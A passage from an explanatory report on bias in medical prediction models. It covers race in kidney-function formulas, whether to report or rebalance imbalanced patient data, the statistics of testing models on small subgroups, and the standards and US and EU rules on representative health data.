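| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Removing race reversed the difference in errors between the groups and increased its size from 3.2 units to 7.5, much as the theory of removal predicts. On accuracy alone, this comparison favors Manski's side, although both formulas gave estimates within 30% of the measured rate for most patients.

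The choice between the formulas depends on more than average accuracy. The old formula's error for Black patients delayed their access to transplants, while the new one's tends to bring it forward. A Black patient whose body produces no more creatinine than a white patient's also had particular reason to object to the old formula, because it raised the estimate of kidney function based on race, which is a poor guide to any one person's muscles. The case for keeping sex in the formula, as the 2021 version does, is stronger because sex is a more direct guide to the body.

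The most promising correction is to also measure cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter from the blood, because its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues found that formulas using both substances, without race, were more accurate than the new formula based on creatinine alone and had smaller differences between Black patients and others. The second blood test adds cost, but it provides information about the patient that race could only approximate.

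## Reporting the imbalance or leaving it alone

Developers don't have to correct an imbalance. The heart clinic could train a model on its 1,000 records as it collected them, and could choose whether to tell doctors that only 30 of the patients were women with heart disease.

### The case for leaving accurate data alone

Two arguments from earlier sections support leaving accurate records as they are. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed that balancing the numbers of sick and healthy patients inflates predicted risks, and that a clinic can find as many sick patients by lowering its threshold instead. Waters and Honenberger argued that a dataset that records a real difference in disease does not need correcting.

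Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) partly agree. Their article, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, an international agreement on how to describe and use health data. They advise people who build datasets to leave the data unmodified where possible, because even well-meant changes, such as adding synthetic patients to a small group, can introduce bias. They also advise anyone who does modify the data to explain why and, ideally, supply the original too.

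Many machine-learning researchers start from the opposite assumption. Brima and Atemkeng (2026), in *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, describe class imbalance as an obstacle that can bias models towards the common outcome. They compared six kinds of model on emergency and intensive-care records from two databases. The two models that received no correction for imbalance had the best average ranks on one database, and a tree-based method did best on the other. This shows that a model can compete without correction, but the six differ in too many ways to prove that correction is useless. The study also scored each model on its single most likely answer, so a low score on a rare outcome may reflect the decision rule rather than the training data.

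The case for leaving data alone applies only to accurate data, and a developer usually cannot confirm accuracy from the records themselves. If doctors have missed heart disease in women, leaving the records alone preserves the error. Leaving the data alone is also no reason to leave the imbalance unreported, because a doctor who receives a model with no description cannot know how few sick women were in its training data.

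### The case for reporting without altering

Alderman and colleagues give the fullest case for describing an imbalance and leaving the correction to others. They found that nobody can judge whether data are biased without knowing what the data are for, and the people who build a dataset rarely know all its future uses. If the heart clinic deleted records to suit one study, it could make the dataset unsuitable for the next. A good description lets each user decide how to handle the imbalance.

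They do not endorse or recommend "fairness methods", the techniques developers use to bring performance in different groups closer together, because researchers still disagree about whether these methods are valid. Developers who use one should explain their reasons, the method and the result.

However, a description helps only readers who can act on it. A doctor who learns that a model was tested on 25 sick women still has to decide what to do for a female patient, who probably never sees the description.

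A report that finds no gap between groups can also be wrongly reassuring. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that this result has at least three possible explanations. There may be no gap, the test may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small. The printed result looks the same in each case. They demonstrated the problem of wrong features on synthetic data, where they knew the right answers. Their tool for diagnosing the cause of a gap was correct in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong variables, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases and showed no sign of failure.

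### The case that reporting is not enough

Cross and colleagues argued that the rarity of melanoma on dark skin does not justify denying patients with dark skin the benefits of AI. Labeling a model "not tested on dark skin" may be honest, but those patients still have no model that works for them.

Alderman and colleagues, who are leading advocates of disclosure, accept part of this argument and treat disclosure as only the first step. Under their recommendations, developers who find uncertain or unequal performance should report the clinical risk and document how they will monitor, manage and reduce it.

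Requiring developers to act on an imbalance can encourage the wrong action. Roy and colleagues compared two adjustments on synthetic patients. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group separately gave more accurate risk estimates but narrowed the gap in only 19 runs. A regulator who demanded smaller gaps would push developers towards separate thresholds, even where a real difference in disease explained the gap and the new thresholds led to worse treatment.

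There are strong reasons to act on an imbalance, but they don't justify making the data look balanced. Many useful actions leave correct records unchanged. A developer can recruit more women, choose a more flexible formula or add a better test. A hospital can decline to use a model on women until someone has tested it on enough of them.

### What a useful report contains

The most basic item to report is a count of patients by group and diagnosis. Totals such as "200 women and 800 men" would not show that only 30 of the women were ill. The count should include patients whose group is unknown. A useful report also lists any missing groups and explains why they are missing.

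Readers also need to know how patients came to be in the data and how they were diagnosed. Alderman and colleagues want the people who build datasets to describe the original setting, how they chose patients from it and how that choice may have changed the mix. For the heart clinic, this would mean saying whether patients needed a referral. Alderman and colleagues also cite heart attacks diagnosed by troponin as an example of a label based on a measurement, and they warn that measurements can be biased too. A report on such data should state the troponin limit and whether it was the same for both sexes.

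Developers should report the model's calibration and error rates in each group at the threshold doctors will use, with a margin of uncertainty. The type of error that deserves most attention depends on the decision. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Roy and colleagues give priority to missed cases because each hour's delay in treatment can lead to deaths. They suggest comparing groups at a fixed alarm rate, since staff learn to ignore alarms when there are too many. A false alarm from a model that predicts death in intensive care can also be serious, because it can prompt a premature conversation about ending treatment.

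Calibration is harder to check once doctors act on a model's predictions. Neher and Wolfson explain that if a high score leads to effective treatment, fewer patients fall ill, and the model seems to have overestimated their risk. If doctors treated more of the high-risk men than the high-risk women, an accurate model would look worse calibrated for men. Researchers should therefore report whether the model influenced the care of the patients in the test. Neher and Wolfson try to correct for the effect of treatment by estimating what would have happened without it.

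Developers must also decide which groups to examine. Alderman and colleagues recommend naming groups at risk in advance and then looking for others. Neher and Wolfson designed an automated search for these other groups, which can find combinations nobody thought to check, such as women under 18. They applied it to six models that predict death after a heart attack. The models' performance consistently varied with age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Searching many groups will turn up some gaps by chance, so the method requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

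### Testing a model on 25 women

Suppose a model flags 20 of 25 sick women and 320 of 400 sick men. Its measured sensitivity s is 80% in both sexes. With n sick patients, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

| Patients | Sick patients tested | Flagged | Sensitivity | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25 | 20 | 80% | ±16 points |
| Men | 400 | 320 | 80% | ±4 points |

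The true sensitivity for women could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 96%, or from 61% to 91% using a formula that works better for small numbers. "No difference between the sexes" would correctly describe the two measurements, but they are very weak evidence that the model is equally sensitive for both.

The margin of error on the difference between the sexes is also about 16 points, and testing another 4,000 sick men would reduce it by only about half a point. As Roy and colleagues put it, the effective sample size is the number of sick patients in the smaller group. With 25 sick women, the true gap would have to be nearly 30 points for a statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

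Whether a gap is statistically significant depends partly on the size of the groups. Roy and colleagues compared 15 ways of dividing their synthetic patients, such as by sex, income or insurance. The number of significant results had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, but 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. Developers should also report that smallest detectable gap, especially when they find no difference.

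Calibration has the same problem. If a disease is rare, the number of cases typically varies by about its square root. Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts 25 cases among women and 400 among men. By chance, the observed total could easily be 40% above or below the prediction for women, compared with 10% for men.

To reach a margin of ±4 points for women, developers need 400 sick women. Sick women make up 3% of the heart clinic's patients, so a random test sample would need about 13,300 people. Sampling only women would reduce that to about 2,670, and sampling only women with a diagnosis would reduce it to 400, plus enough healthy women to measure specificity.

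This kind of oversampling makes the estimate of sensitivity more precise without distorting it, because sensitivity depends only on sick patients. Oversampling the training data in the same way would inflate women's predicted risks, as class resampling does.

Some test results need correcting when the share of sick patients in the test set differs from the share in the clinic. Suppose the test set has 400 sick and 400 healthy women. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the model will flag 320 of the sick women and 80 of the healthy ones, so its positive predictive value will appear to be 80%. To match a clinic where 15% of women are sick, each sick woman should get a weight of 0.3 (15% divided by 50%) and each healthy woman a weight of 1.7 (85% divided by 50%). The positive predictive value is then 96/(96 + 136), or 41%. The same weights should be used when measuring calibration.

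The additional women must also resemble the sick women in the target population. If they all came from a specialist hospital that treats advanced disease, the model would probably detect their illness more easily, and its measured sensitivity would be too high.

### How often researchers and companies disclose this

Researchers often leave out even basic facts about their data, as Straw and colleagues found in heart-failure papers and Alipour and colleagues found in skin-image collections. Alderman and colleagues cite reviews from several fields of medicine that found patients' characteristics too poorly recorded to judge who was represented in the datasets.

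Disclosure about approved devices is no better. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% did not report their ages. These figures come from public documents, so the FDA may have seen more. But hospitals choose products from public information, and Neher and Wolfson cite an estimate that 65% of American hospitals were using prediction models in 2023.

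### What standards and laws require

The STANDING Together group published the first version of its *Recommendations for Diversity, Inclusivity, and Generalisability in Artificial Intelligence Health Technologies* in October 2023. The journal article of December 2024 contains 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. There was a little less agreement than readers might infer from those numbers, because the online votes could remove an item only if 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that level. A final meeting of 26 people removed three items. The recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator or funder could make them compulsory.

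TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for research papers about prediction models. It says researchers should report differences between key demographic groups in the data, and performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals. Researchers who corrected class imbalance should also say why and how they did so, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Following the checklist makes a study easier to judge, but the model may still be poor.

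The FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts agreed in 2021 that data should represent the intended patients, as Alderman and colleagues note. In January 2025 the FDA issued more detailed draft guidance on devices that use AI. It recommends that companies explain how their data represent the intended patients and report how their devices perform in relevant subgroups. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even when final.

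Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could harm health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps against them. As of late 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

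eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) sets out an American rule, 45 CFR 92.210, for hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patients. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. The rule also covers tools without AI, such as a printed risk chart.

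A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the affected provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026), which confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

A later change may weaken Section 92.210 in practice. According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), the US health department has stopped using disparate impact to identify discrimination under Title VI, the civil-rights law that covers race, colour and national origin but not sex. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, whatever its purpose. Section 92.210 has a separate legal basis but relies partly on Title VI, so it is unclear how regulators will now treat a tool that unintentionally works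 worse on dark skin.

The other change affects what hospitals can find out about predictive tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes the "model cards" that developers of certified health software had to supply for these tools. The cards listed the intended patients, the training data, known risks and how the developer had tested the tool on outside data. Regulators expected hospitals to learn from these disclosures whether a tool used race, sex or age, according to DLA Piper (2024).

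In October 2026 the government issued a rule that ends the model-card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule also removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, and *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) puts the expected savings at $1.5 billion. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026, based on the publication schedule in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Hospitals will still have to identify tools that use sex or race, but they will have to ask developers for the information or find it themselves.

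### Representative data or equal shares

Where these documents set a standard for the data, it is that the data should represent the people on whom the model will be used. None of them requires equal numbers of women and men, or of patients with light and dark skin.

| Document | Force in late 2026 | Whom the data should represent | Treatment of physiological differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Intended patients, including groups at risk of worse results | Discusses biological and social causes separately |
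| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary unless a journal requires it | No standard, but authors must describe the sample | No separate treatment |
| FDA guidance | Recommendation | Intended patients | No separate rule |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Not yet applicable to medical devices | People on whom the system will be used | No separate rule |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | In force | No standard for data | No separate rule |

A dataset can represent the intended patients and still contain too few of them to test a model. Alderman and colleagues treat small samples and unrepresentative samples as separate causes of poor accuracy, but they give no minimum number for any group. Regulators told them it was hard to know where to set the threshold. A representative collection of 10,000 American melanomas, with 48 Black patients, could therefore meet a requirement for representative data and still leave the model's sensitivity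 for those patients very uncertain.

STANDING Together comes closest to separating physiological differences from other differences between patient groups. It says that bias in health care can reflect clinically irrelevant differences between groups. If hormones gave one group a higher rate of heart disease, that difference would not be bias in this sense. Alderman and colleagues also cite sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder whose gene is particularly common in Black people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa. They contrast it with links between race and illness that come from poverty or discrimination, and warn that models which use race in those cases may perpetuate a social bias.

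That warning is sound when race stands in for something a doctor could measure directly. It is less useful for deciding whether to use a risk factor at all, because patients whose illness has a social cause, like the factory workers in the earlier example, are still ill. Alderman and colleagues do not forbid the use of such characteristics, but they want developers to report and justify it.

The duty to identify tools under Section 92.210 depends on a model's inputs, not on its data. A heart model that calculates the rise in risk with age separately for women and men uses sex as an input, so a hospital must identify it and consider the risk of discrimination. A model without sex as an input could be much less accurate for women and still fall outside that duty, although the general ban on discrimination would apply. A hospital that checked only inputs could therefore miss the worse model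 while reviewing the better one.
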